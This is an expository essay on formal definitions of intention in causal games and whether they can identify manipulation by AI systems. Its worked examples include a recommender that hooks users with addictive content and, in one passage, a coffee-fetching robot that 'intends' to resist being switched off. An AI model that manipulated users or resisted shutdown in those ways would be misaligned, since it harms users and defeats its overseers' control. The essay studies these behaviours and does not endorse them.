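# Intention and deception defined in causal games, and whether the definitions capture manipulation

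## Causal models of agents, and what manipulation is

A causal game is a mathematical model of how the decisions of one or more agents lead to outcomes. Since 2018, computer scientists have used such models to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason for acting as it does if the outcome were going to happen anyway. They have then used intention to define deception. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) count manipulation among the concepts that also depend on intention, which suggests that it might be defined in the same way.

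### Why manipulation is hard to define

Manipulation is influence that seems to be neither rational persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and won't use force, but he can still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his option, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. People call all of these manipulation. But "neither persuasion nor coercion" is too broad to be a definition, because it also covers dressing up for a job interview, or a graphic warning that puts a smoker off cigarettes without telling her anything new. Positive definitions tend to be too narrow. Defining manipulation as trickery excludes nagging, which is done openly, while defining it as pressure excludes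 quiet misdirection. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and says that philosophy lacks a broad theory of it before offering his own.

Many accounts of manipulation refer to what the manipulator is trying to do. Some of the philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include "intentionally" in the definition, while others require only a certain carelessness about how the influence works. The literature on AI has the same split. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing notions along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find that some definitions require intent and others avoid the issue. Intent is especially hard to apply to machines, because researchers have not agreed on what would count as a machine trying to do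 anything. Causal models are attractive because they give "trying" a meaning that researchers can calculate with and sometimes test.

### A recommender as a causal model

Ward and colleagues illustrate their models with a content recommender. A user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability. The system knows her preference from past interactions and shows her comedy, drama or addictive content. She watches if the content matches her preference or is addictive, and otherwise she doesn't. The system's utility is 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't.

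The model has one variable for each part of this story. The user's preference, X, and whether she watches, H, are chance variables, meaning that no agent in the model chooses their values. What the system shows, D, is a decision variable. What the system gets as a result, U, is a utility variable, which always takes numbers as values. Arrows run from causes to effects, so X and D each have an arrow to H, because both the preference and the content affect whether she watches, and H has an arrow to U.

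There is also an arrow from X to D, an information link, which means that the system observes the preference before it decides. Without this link, the system would have to guess. Showing comedy to everyone would succeed only half the time, while addictive content would still work on everyone, so the system's only best option would be the objectionable one, addictive content.

Every variable except the decision has a function that determines its value from its causes. For instance, the function for H returns "watch" if D equals X or D is addictive, and "not watch" otherwise. The decision has no function until the agent picks one, called its policy, which gives a decision for each possible observation. The recommender has two possible observations and three possible decisions for each, so it has nine possible policies.

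All the randomness in these models comes from outside factors, which feed into the variables and which no agent controls. A setting is one complete assignment of values to those factors. In the recommender example, only the factor that determines the user's preference matters, so there are in effect two settings, each with probability one half. The setting and the policy together determine the value of every variable. If the user is a drama fan and the policy is to show comedy to everyone, then D is comedy, she doesn't watch, and U is 0.

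An agent must choose its policy without knowing which setting it will face, so in these models a policy's score is its expected utility, which is its average utility over all settings, weighted by their probabilities. Four of the nine policies show the range of expected utilities.

| Policy | Shown to a comedy fan | Shown to a drama fan | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | comedy | drama | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |
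| Addictive | addictive | addictive | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |
| Comedy for everyone | comedy | comedy | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ |
| Always the wrong genre | drama | comedy | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 |

Ward and colleagues name two optimal policies, the helpful one and the addictive one, and they also call the second "manipulative". Both give the system the same utility, but most people would object only to the addictive one. Two mixtures of these policies are also optimal, since the system could show matching content to one kind of fan and addictive content to the other, but they don't affect this contrast.

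The example is a drastic simplification. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender can't get anyone addicted in a single step, and that a system which optimises over many steps has more room to shift its users. Ward and colleagues adapted the example from Evans and Kasirzadeh, whose version follows the user's state over time and gives the system an incentive to change the user so that later rewards come more easily. In the simplified version, the user's preference never changes. Restricting the model to one decision is less limiting than it may seem, because that decision can represent the choice of a whole plan in a longer problem. A harder problem is that it is often unclear which variables and arrows are right for a real system, and a user's beliefs and preferences are not neatly separated.

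### Changing the mechanism

A causal model can be used to work out the effects of an intervention, which replaces the mechanism that determines a variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Suppose we replace the function for H with one on which addictive content doesn't tempt the user, so she watches only content that matches her preference. The addictive policy now earns 0, and the helpful policy still earns 1. Or suppose we make H equal to "watch" no matter what the system shows. Then all nine policies earn 1, and the system has no reason to prefer any of them. The definition of intention starts from interventions of this second kind, which guarantee an outcome.

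It also matters when the agent learns of an intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) separates interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made after. In the example of the user who resists temptation, if the change comes first, the system knows about it and drops the addictive policy. If the change comes after the system has settled on that policy, it keeps showing addictive content and earns nothing.

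Counterfactual questions need more than an intervention. To answer one, we hold the setting fixed at what it actually was, change the decision, and work out what follows. For example, suppose a drama fan has just watched something addictive. Because she is a drama fan, she would not have watched a comedy instead, but she would have watched a drama. Probabilities are generally not enough to answer such questions. We need the functions that determine each variable, and a model that supplies them is called "structural".

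*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), a review of work that joins causality to game theory, leaves out this last step, the counterfactual level, because its practical utility is still "under scrutiny". The doubt is reasonable for real users, since nobody can rerun the same evening with the same person and a different video. But an intention concerns a particular occasion. If a user would have watched whatever the system did, we don't want to say the system intended her to watch, so we need to know what would have happened in her case.

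### One agent or several

The recommender model is a structural causal influence model, which has a single agent. A structural causal game extends this to several agents, each with its own decision and utility variables. In the influence model, the user is represented only by a function from content to watching. She has no utility, so nothing is good or bad for her. To turn the model into a game, we would make watching her decision and give her a utility of her own. That utility might be lower after an evening of addictive content, and she could then learn to close the app.

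When a model has several agents, the best policy for one depends on the policies of the others. Modellers therefore usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives a small game of this sort. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target, the agent whose decision the signaller influences, sees this action and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if it is not attacked. It also earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

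In one equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only those who retreat. A weak signaller defends because it earns 2 by doing so, whereas if it retreated it would be attacked and earn 1. The target does best not to attack a signaller that defends, because nine in ten signallers are strong. The information link from the signaller's decision to the target's lets the signaller influence the target, much as the arrow from content to watching allows influence in the recommender. Here, though, the target has its own reasons for responding as it does.

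A model of either kind can represent the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Suppose the recommender's own model contains the user who resists temptation, but its actual users are as easy to hook as before. The helpful policy is then the only optimal one in the recommender's model, although the addictive policy would do just as well in the world. Ward and colleagues use the agent's own model when they ask what it intends, since we ordinarily judge people's intentions by what they believed and wanted. They use a model of the world to infer intentions from behaviour, because a trained system's beliefs are hard to inspect. Hammond and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by assuming that all agents know the true parameters of the game.

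### Which systems are agents

So far, the modeller has simply declared that the recommender is an agent and the user is not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test. An agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe fails, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

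Their worked example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If we change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, the two probabilities of getting the cheese swap and the mouse starts going left. This switch is the evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

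We can apply the same test to the recommender by giving it users who resist addictive content, letting it learn about them, and seeing whether it switches from the addictive policy to the helpful one. Sahbane and colleagues adopt this notion of agency because their definitions of belief and intention also depend on how the agent would adapt. Carroll and colleagues also see a link to manipulation, because a change in behaviour that preserves a system's influence over a human looks like the product of planning.

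By this test, a thermostat is not an agent on its own, because it doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does pass, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. After training, the policy is frozen and generally won't respond to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. So if a company trains a recommender once and then leaves it alone, the agent that "chose" the addictive policy is the recommender together with its training. This makes it harder to attribute an intention to the recommender alone. Carroll and colleagues insist that, in any case, talk of a system's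 intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

The helpful policy and the addictive policy earn the same utility, and an agent could adopt either one because the user will watch. When does a definition based on the agent's reasons identify manipulation correctly, and when does it fail?

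## When an agent intends an outcome

In causal games, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. This idea goes back to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They assume that the agent maximises its expected utility, so anyone who knows its beliefs and utilities can calculate what it would have done instead.

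### Influencing a variable and bringing about a value

In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. If he puts the chance of jail at one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose we guarantee that Rufus dies whatever Louis does. Doing nothing is then worth 100 and Louis has no reason to plant the bomb, so he intended to kill Rufus. If we guarantee Sibella's death instead, doing nothing is still worth 0 and he still plants the bomb, so her death was a side effect.

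This simple test fails when an agent has more than one reason to act. Suppose Louis wants both of them dead, and each death is worth 50 to him. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If we guarantee one death, doing nothing is worth only 50, so he plants the bomb to cause the other. The test then implies that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow us to guarantee several outcomes together. With both deaths guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 100 and Louis stays at home. They also require the set of outcomes to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would have been enough to change his choice. Otherwise Sibella's death would count as intended in the original story, where Louis didn't care about it.

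Under the paper's definition, an agent intends to influence a variable by its action if the variable belongs to a minimal set with this property: when we fix the variables in the set at the values they would take after the action, some alternative action has at least as much expected utility as the original.

Intending to influence a variable doesn't specify which value the agent wants. Suppose a doctor removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could cure the patient's cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to influence whether the patient lived, but didn't intend to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also define what it means to intend to bring about a particular value. The agent must intend to influence the variable and regard the value as a possible result of its action, and no other possible value of that variable may have a higher expected utility.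 In the doctor's case, the intended value is the patient's survival.

They concede that "intends" is an odd word when success is unlikely. We would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win five million dollars, and that a doctor hopes for a cure when the chance of one is 30%. Someone who hopes may also be happy with any of several results, such as any large prize. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds it too extreme in some situations to require that the outcome be the best possible one, because an outcome can be good enough to aim at without being the best.

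The results also depend on which alternatives we consider. Daniel, a philanthropist, gets 1 unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports and loses 1 unit to overhead if he runs any programme. A large programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, which is worth 8. A small one supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, which is worth 6. He chooses the large programme, and we would say he intends to support both schools and clinics. But if he were going to get the 5 schools anyway, the small programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch to it. The schools are enough to make him switch, so the clinics drop out of the minimal set. The clinics stay in the set if we compare his choice only with doing nothing. Doing nothing would be worth 5 with the schools guaranteed, 4 with the clinics guaranteed and 9 with both, so he would need both to do better than 8.

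For this reason, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose a reference set of alternative actions. Doing nothing is often a natural action to include, and they sometimes add what society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about the right set.

People may also disagree about which variables a model should have. In the "loop" version of the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track that leads back to them. The trolley will stop only because it hits a man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the hit but not the death, since guaranteeing the death alone would not stop the trolley. If the model has a single variable for both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate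 when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

Hammond and colleagues adapt the 2018 definition to games with several agents. They judge an agent's decision by that agent's utility, given all the agents' policies, and keep the other conditions the same. In their example, one warehouse robot can move quickly, at the risk of breaking something, and a second robot can patrol, which obstructs the first. The patrolling robot does not intend the obstruction, because if it were guaranteed the utility it gets from patrolling, it would have no reason to patrol, whatever happened to the other robot.

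### One outcome, several outcomes, several settings

Ward and colleagues keep the idea behind intending to influence a variable but replace the account of which value the agent intends. They build their own definition in three steps.

In the simplest version of the definition, which covers a single outcome, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to burn down the garage, so he intended to collect the insurance. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire to get the money even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

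Because we now guarantee a particular outcome, we no longer need to ask which value of the variable is best. Ward and colleagues show this with Ashton's example of a robot surgeon. The patient will certainly die without surgery and has a low chance of surviving with it, say one in ten. The robot operates and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because guaranteeing death without surgery changes nothing and so doesn't make withholding surgery as good as operating. If survival without surgery were guaranteed, however, the robot would have no reason to operate. So if the patient had lived, the robot would have caused the survival intentionally.

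A second example shows why we sometimes need to consider several outcomes together. Alice donates to charity to help people, to seem good to her friends, and to get the tax deduction. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3. One benefit alone would not be enough to make her donate, but all three give her 6 − 3 = 3. If she kept her money and got one benefit anyway, she would have 2, so she would still rather donate. The single-outcome version therefore implies that she intended none of the benefits. If she got two benefits anyway, she would have 4, so she would rather keep her money.

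Ward and colleagues therefore say that an agent intended an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set that would make the alternative just as good, and no smaller part of that set would do so. With these numbers, any two of the benefits form such a set, so Alice intended all three. She didn't intend to get the newsletter, because any set that makes the alternative just as good would still do so if the newsletter were removed.

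The final step excludes outcomes that an agent wants but gets by luck. For example, a spy might send signals to enemy submarines, hoping to lead them into a minefield that may lie to their east or west. Sometimes a signal is lost and the submarines choose a direction at random. If they happen to choose the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted, but he did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever signal he had sent.

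To separate luck from intention, we must choose the settings in which we guarantee the outcome. Suppose one signal in five is lost. The spy then succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. If he had sent the submarines the opposite way, he would have succeeded only through a lost signal and a lucky guess, with probability 0.1. Guaranteeing success in just the settings where the signal arrives is enough to raise this to 0.9, so we leave out the others. The spy therefore intentionally leads the submarines to the minefield only when his signal reaches them.

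### The full definition

A contextual intervention is the formal tool for guaranteeing an outcome in some settings but not others. It replaces a variable's mechanism in the chosen settings and leaves it unchanged in the rest. In the recommender example, a contextual intervention could make drama fans watch no matter what the system shows, while comedy fans still respond to the content.

Suppose an agent follows a policy π, and let EU stand for expected utility. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if there is a set of variables **Y** that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in **Y**, and a reference policy π′, such that:

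1. e is among the settings chosen for O.
2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with each variable in **Y** fixed, in its chosen settings, at the value it would have under π).
3. The inequality no longer holds if we remove any of the variables in **Y** or any of their chosen settings.

The left side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy, π′, if the chosen results of π still occurred. When the right side is at least as large, those results are enough to explain why the agent preferred π to π′. The minimality condition removes results that play no part in that explanation, such as Alice's newsletter or the submarines' lucky guesses. Each variable has its own set of settings because an agent may care about different things in different circumstances. The definition also extends to several outcomes at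 once, if e is among the chosen settings for all of them.

Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention because both sides of the inequality use the agent's own causal model and utility. They define a behavioural version separately.

Ashton raises a difficulty with the 2018 definition that applies to any definition of this kind. To apply such a definition, we need to know the utility of situations that can't occur. For example, if someone blows up a plane for the insurance, we need to know whether they would get any utility from a payout when no plane has exploded. In Bob's case, we have to suppose that he gets the money while his garage is still standing, which is easy to imagine. A recommender that earns utility only from watching raises no problem either. It is less clear what to do when an agent's utility depends on how an outcome came about.

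### Working through the recommender

Suppose the recommender follows the addictive policy, which earns 1, and the reference policy is comedy for everyone, which earns ½. If the user were guaranteed to watch when she prefers drama, as she does under the addictive policy, comedy for everyone would earn ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, matching the addictive policy. Without the guarantee it earns only ½, so the guarantee is minimal. The recommender therefore intentionally causes the user to watch when she prefers drama.

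In the setting where she prefers comedy, this comparison doesn't reveal an intention. She would watch under either policy, so guaranteeing that she watches makes no difference. But other reference policies give different results.

| Reference policy | Expected utility | Who must be guaranteed to watch to raise it to 1 | In which settings the addictive policy intentionally causes watching |
|---|---|---|---|
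| Comedy for everyone | ½ | drama fans | user prefers drama |
| Drama for everyone | ½ | comedy fans | user prefers comedy |
| Always the wrong genre | 0 | both | both |
| Helpful | 1 | nobody | neither |

Ward and colleagues require only that some reference policy yields the result, so if the reference set contains the policy of always showing the wrong genre, the recommender intends watching in both settings. The last row is more troublesome because the helpful policy earns 1 without any guarantee, which leaves nothing for an intention to explain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with the best alternative in the reference set. If that set included the helpful policy, their definition would imply that the recommender does not intend to influence anything. Ward and colleagues avoid this only if we test minimality against the same reference policy used in the inequality, and not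 against every policy in the set.

The calculation does not depend on how the recommender gets the user to watch. When compared with recommending comedy to everyone, the helpful policy also intentionally causes the drama fan to watch. Intending the user to watch is therefore not enough to tell the two policies apart.

Next, Ward and colleagues suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app on. The app then keeps playing, which is the best outcome for the recommender, but the recommender cannot make her fall asleep. For example, let the user be a comedy fan with probability 0.4, a drama fan with probability 0.4, and asleep with probability 0.2, and let a night of unattended play be worth 5 to the recommender.

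The addictive policy now earns 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, and comedy for everyone earns 1.4. If we guarantee that the drama fan watches, comedy for everyone also earns 1.8. If we guarantee only that the app plays to the sleeping user, comedy for everyone still earns 1.4, because that was going to happen anyway. So the recommender intentionally causes the drama fan to watch, but does not intentionally cause the app to play all night.

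Under the 2018 definition, by contrast, the recommender does intend to influence how much the user watches. But a night of unattended play is the value of that variable with the highest utility, so it is the only value the recommender intends to bring about. This is wrong because the recommender cannot affect whether the user falls asleep, and because it chose addictive content to get people who are awake to watch.

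The fault lies in the step from variables to values, and the notion of influencing a variable can be kept. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent who intends to influence a variable in the 2018 sense intentionally causes at least one of its outcomes in some setting. They start by fixing the variable in every setting, as the 2018 definition does, and then remove settings for as long as the inequality still holds. At least one setting must remain, because otherwise the variable would not have belonged to a minimal set.

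### Causes and paths

Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. They use Halpern's definition of an actual cause. In the simplest case, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred if the agent had decided differently.

The full definition also lets us hold other variables at their actual values, to handle cases with a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy was waiting to throw his own rock if she didn't, so the bottle would have shattered anyway. If we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw, the bottle would have stayed intact without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause of the shattering.

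The proof relies on minimality. Suppose the outcome in some setting would have been the same under the reference policy. Then guaranteeing it in that setting makes no difference, and we could remove the setting without affecting the inequality. But we can't remove anything from a minimal set. So the outcome must be different under the reference policy, which means it depended on the agent's decision. The argument is simplest when we guarantee only one outcome, since fixing one of several can change another. Ward and colleagues conclude that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same whatever policy it followed, and they apply this to the sleeping user.

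We can sometimes rule out an intention by looking at the arrows in a model. If an agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable, there must be a path of arrows from its decision to that variable, and from that variable to the agent's utility. If there is no path from the decision, the variable has the same value under every policy, while guaranteeing the value of a variable with no path to utility doesn't increase the agent's utility. In either case we could remove the variable from **Y**, which contradicts minimality.

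Bob's decision, for example, affects Alice's car, but the car doesn't affect his utility. The recommender's decision doesn't affect the user's preference, even though that preference affects the recommender's utility, so in this model the recommender can't intend to change what she likes. It could intend to in a model where what she watches today shapes what she likes tomorrow.

A path makes intention possible but doesn't guarantee it. Ward and colleagues prove that for any graph with such a path, there are some functions and probabilities for which the agent intentionally causes the outcome. In their construction, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and utility depends only on the last. With different functions, the agent might not care about the outcome.

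The same condition on paths applies to instrumental control incentives, which Everitt and colleagues introduced to formalise instrumental goals, those an agent pursues as a means to something else. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision for which the agent's expected utility would change if the variable took the value it would have had after that decision, while everything else followed the policy. In the original recommender example, there is such an incentive on watching. If users responded to whatever they saw as though it were comedy, drama fans would not watch, and every optimal policy would earn ½ instead of 1.

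An instrumental control incentive is a property of all the optimal policies in a model, whereas an intention concerns the policy an agent follows, even a bad one. A recommender that shows comedy to everyone is not optimal, but it still intends comedy fans to watch. It earns ½, while always showing the wrong genre earns 0. If comedy fans were guaranteed to watch, the wrong-genre policy would also earn ½.

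### Ashton's seven requirements

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) draws on criminal law to set out seven requirements for a definition of intent. He chose law over psychology or ethics because he thinks a definition with legal precedent is more likely to protect programmers from legal action. Ward and colleagues claim that their definition meets six of the seven.

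Two of the requirements concern foresight. An agent can intend only results it foresees its action could cause, and we must judge its foresight by the agent's own beliefs. English law once applied an objective test, under which a defendant intended the natural consequences of his act whether or not he foresaw them, but soon abandoned it.

In a well-known philosophical example, another Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian is a stranger whose death brings him no benefit. Ward and colleagues' definition uses the agent's model throughout, so it gives the right answer and meets both requirements.

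Ashton also requires that an intended result be foreseeable, but it need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but kills his victim, intended to kill him. Otherwise, people could attempt crimes with impunity whenever success was unlikely. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result. The assassin thought the shot worth taking only because of the settings in which it hits, and we need to guarantee the death only in those settings, however improbable they are. Low odds matter less in law here than they did to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who preferred to speak of hoping in such cases.

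Intent should also not depend on success. Ward and colleagues say their definition meets this requirement because intention depends on the agent's model, not on reality. This works when the agent fails because of a mistaken belief. If an assassin fires a gun that he wrongly believes is loaded, the victim dies in his model, and he intends the death.

The definition works less well for bad luck that the agent's own model allows for. In the setting where the robot surgeon's patient dies, the robot doesn't intentionally cause survival, because the patient doesn't survive. We can still say that the robot operated for the sake of the settings in which the patient lives, but that describes its policy as a whole, and the definition applies to one setting at a time. The 2018 definition is simpler in this respect. As Ashton notes, it doesn't require the intended outcome to occur, which suits a legal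 system that punishes failed attempts.

The law also holds that someone who intends an end intends the necessary means. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist being switched off before it finishes. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so it intends each of them. It is harder to say whether a manipulator intends its means in the same way.

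Minimality sometimes excludes an end the agent is pursuing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades and the job they will get her at 10 each. Studying lowers her utility by 1, so it is worth 19 overall. If we guarantee her grades, she gets the job as well, and not studying is worth 20. If we guarantee only the job, not studying is worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough on its own, and minimality excludes the job, even though she wants it just as much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment at getting good grades. We can then guarantee the accomplishment and the job together without guaranteeing the grades. In Ward and colleagues' models, a separate utility variable for the grades can serve the same purpose.

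Ashton also requires commitment: an agent can intend a result that depends on its later actions only if it is already committed to those actions. Ward and colleagues meet this requirement by having the agent choose a whole policy, which settles its future decisions in advance. Because their model assumes commitment, the definition can't be used to find out whether a real agent would stick to its plan.

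The remaining requirement is that an agent can indirectly intend a side effect. Ashton's example is a plane owner who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. Ashton assigns the payout a value of 100, going shopping instead a value of 1, and the deaths a negative value k, so bombing the plane is worth 100 + k. If we guarantee the payout, shopping is worth 101, more than the bombing, so he intends to get the money. If we guarantee the deaths, shopping is worth 1 + k, which is 99 less than the bombing whatever k is, so he does not intend the deaths under either the 2018 definition or Ward and colleagues'.

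Lawyers would say he lacks direct intent to kill but has oblique intent, which in England can be enough for murder. Ward and colleagues aim to capture only direct intent, so they accept this result.

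## Having a reason and acting for it

Ward and colleagues intend their definition to capture the reasons for which an agent makes its decision. Philosophers call these motivating reasons, to distinguish them from considerations that would merely justify the act. People often have several good reasons for what they do but act on only some of them, so a definition of intention has to pick out the reasons they acted on.

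### Davidson's challenge

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not act for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry would also like a bottle of cream soda, and he believes Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Either desire, together with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip. On Davidson's view, the desire for a haircut explains the trip only because it caused Larry to go. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, takes the main argument to be that there is no real alternative to this causal account, and "Davidson's challenge" is to find one.

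Causal games offer a possible alternative, because they contain no variables for wanting or believing. They replace Davidson's "because" with a comparison of expected utilities. Suppose the haircut and the soda are each worth 5 to Larry and the walk reduces his utility by 4. Going is then worth 6 and staying at home is worth 0. If he were guaranteed one of the two even at home, staying would be worth 5, which is still less than going. If he were guaranteed both, staying would be worth 10. The haircut and the soda therefore form a minimal set, and the definition implies that Larry intends to get both.

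That is the wrong answer if the soda played no part in his decision. We could correct it by setting the soda's value to 0, but Larry does want the soda. With that change, the utilities would describe what moved him, which is what we were using the definition to find out.

The problem hardly arises for an ideal maximiser, since every benefit it values counts towards the total it maximises. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, as Ashton restates them, count an action as intended only if it maximised the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues allow for policies that aren't optimal, but their inequality explains a choice only if the agent chose by making a comparison like it. If Larry walks to Gus's shop out of habit, his utilities are the same, so the definition gives the same result.

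In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru thinks that others have already met Davidson's challenge, but he defends Davidson's conclusion that reasons cause actions on different grounds. He argues that people often do what they have reason to do, and that this would be an extraordinary coincidence if their reasons didn't cause their actions. The causal models start from the same regularity but assume it has no exceptions.

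One non-causal answer to Davidson is to consider what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In an example from Löhrer and Sehon, Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. She would not have eaten it if it weren't healthy, but she would have eaten it if it weren't delicious, so she ate it for her health. This test also works for Larry if he would never walk to the shop just for a soda. If he got a haircut at home, he would stay there, even though he values the soda more than he minds the walk. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, which depends on whether the agent changes its policy, would get this right. But they prove that it agrees with the subjective definition only for an agent that responds optimally to every intervention, and Larry doesn't if he ignores a worthwhile soda.

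But suppose Larry sets out only to get the haircut, though if he already had it, he would think of the soda and set out for that. He would still go if we guaranteed him either the haircut or the soda, but would stay at home if we guaranteed both. He would make the same choices if he were going for both reasons, so we can't distinguish the two cases by comparing his choices under these guarantees. Similarly, if Billy was waiting to throw next, we can't find out who broke a bottle merely by asking whether it would have broken without Suzy's throw.

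Legal definitions keep the requirement that a person act because of their reason. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites Duff's, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Under another test the paper quotes, we intend an effect if we would consider our action a failure without it. This test does separate the two Larrys. If Larry set out only for the haircut and came home with only a soda, he would consider the trip a failure, even though the soda was worth the walk. But to apply the test, we must already know what he was trying to do.

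For a trained system, the link between a reason and an act might lie in its training. The same paper considers agents trained by reinforcement learning that have no model of the world and do no planning. It suggests that if an act made some result more likely during training, and training therefore made the act more frequent, the agent now acts because the act makes that result more likely. By the paper's own account, this may stretch the word "belief". Experiments on what causes a language model's false answers test for the link more directly.

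### Getting what you want in the wrong way

Davidson's own answer has a well-known gap. He describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have justified it, but he didn't let go intentionally. The reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and Speaks points out that this is hard to spell out.

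The modeller of a causal game chooses which variables are decisions, and so assumes part of the answer. If we model the climber's loosening grip as a decision, the definition implies that he intended to be rid of the weight, but if we model it as a chance variable, he decided nothing and so intended nothing. The second model is right, but we need to know that he slipped before we can choose it.

Louis, the nephew whose nerves make him run over the uncle he is driving to kill, also gets what he wants in the wrong way. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, he doesn't kill his uncle intentionally, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is. Because the definition relies on the agent's own model, it also handles some outcomes that happen in a way the agent didn't foresee. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs,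 which trample the victim to death. If the man's model doesn't include the pigs, the victim survives a missed shot in that model, so under the definition the man doesn't intentionally cause the death.

This solution, however, doesn't depend on Louis's nerves. The reasoning would be the same if he had skidded on ice. Ward and colleagues don't discuss what happens when his beliefs are right, so suppose Louis knows that his uncle often walks along this road and knows how nervous he gets. If he sets out, he expects to reach the house and shoot his uncle with probability 0.8, to lose control of the car and hit his uncle with probability 0.1, and to fail with probability 0.1. His uncle's death adds 100 to his utility, and making the trip subtracts 5.

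Setting out is worth 90 − 5 = 85. If we guarantee the death only in the settings where Louis would shoot, staying at home is worth 80, which is less than 85. If we also guarantee it in the settings where he loses control, staying at home is worth 90. Both kinds of setting are needed, so the definition implies that Louis intentionally causes the death when he loses control, although he was trying to keep the car on the road. If the trip cost 20 instead, setting out would be worth 70, the shooting settings would be enough on their own, and the death in the collision would no longer be intentional. But the cost of the trip is irrelevant to whether he ran his uncle over on purpose.

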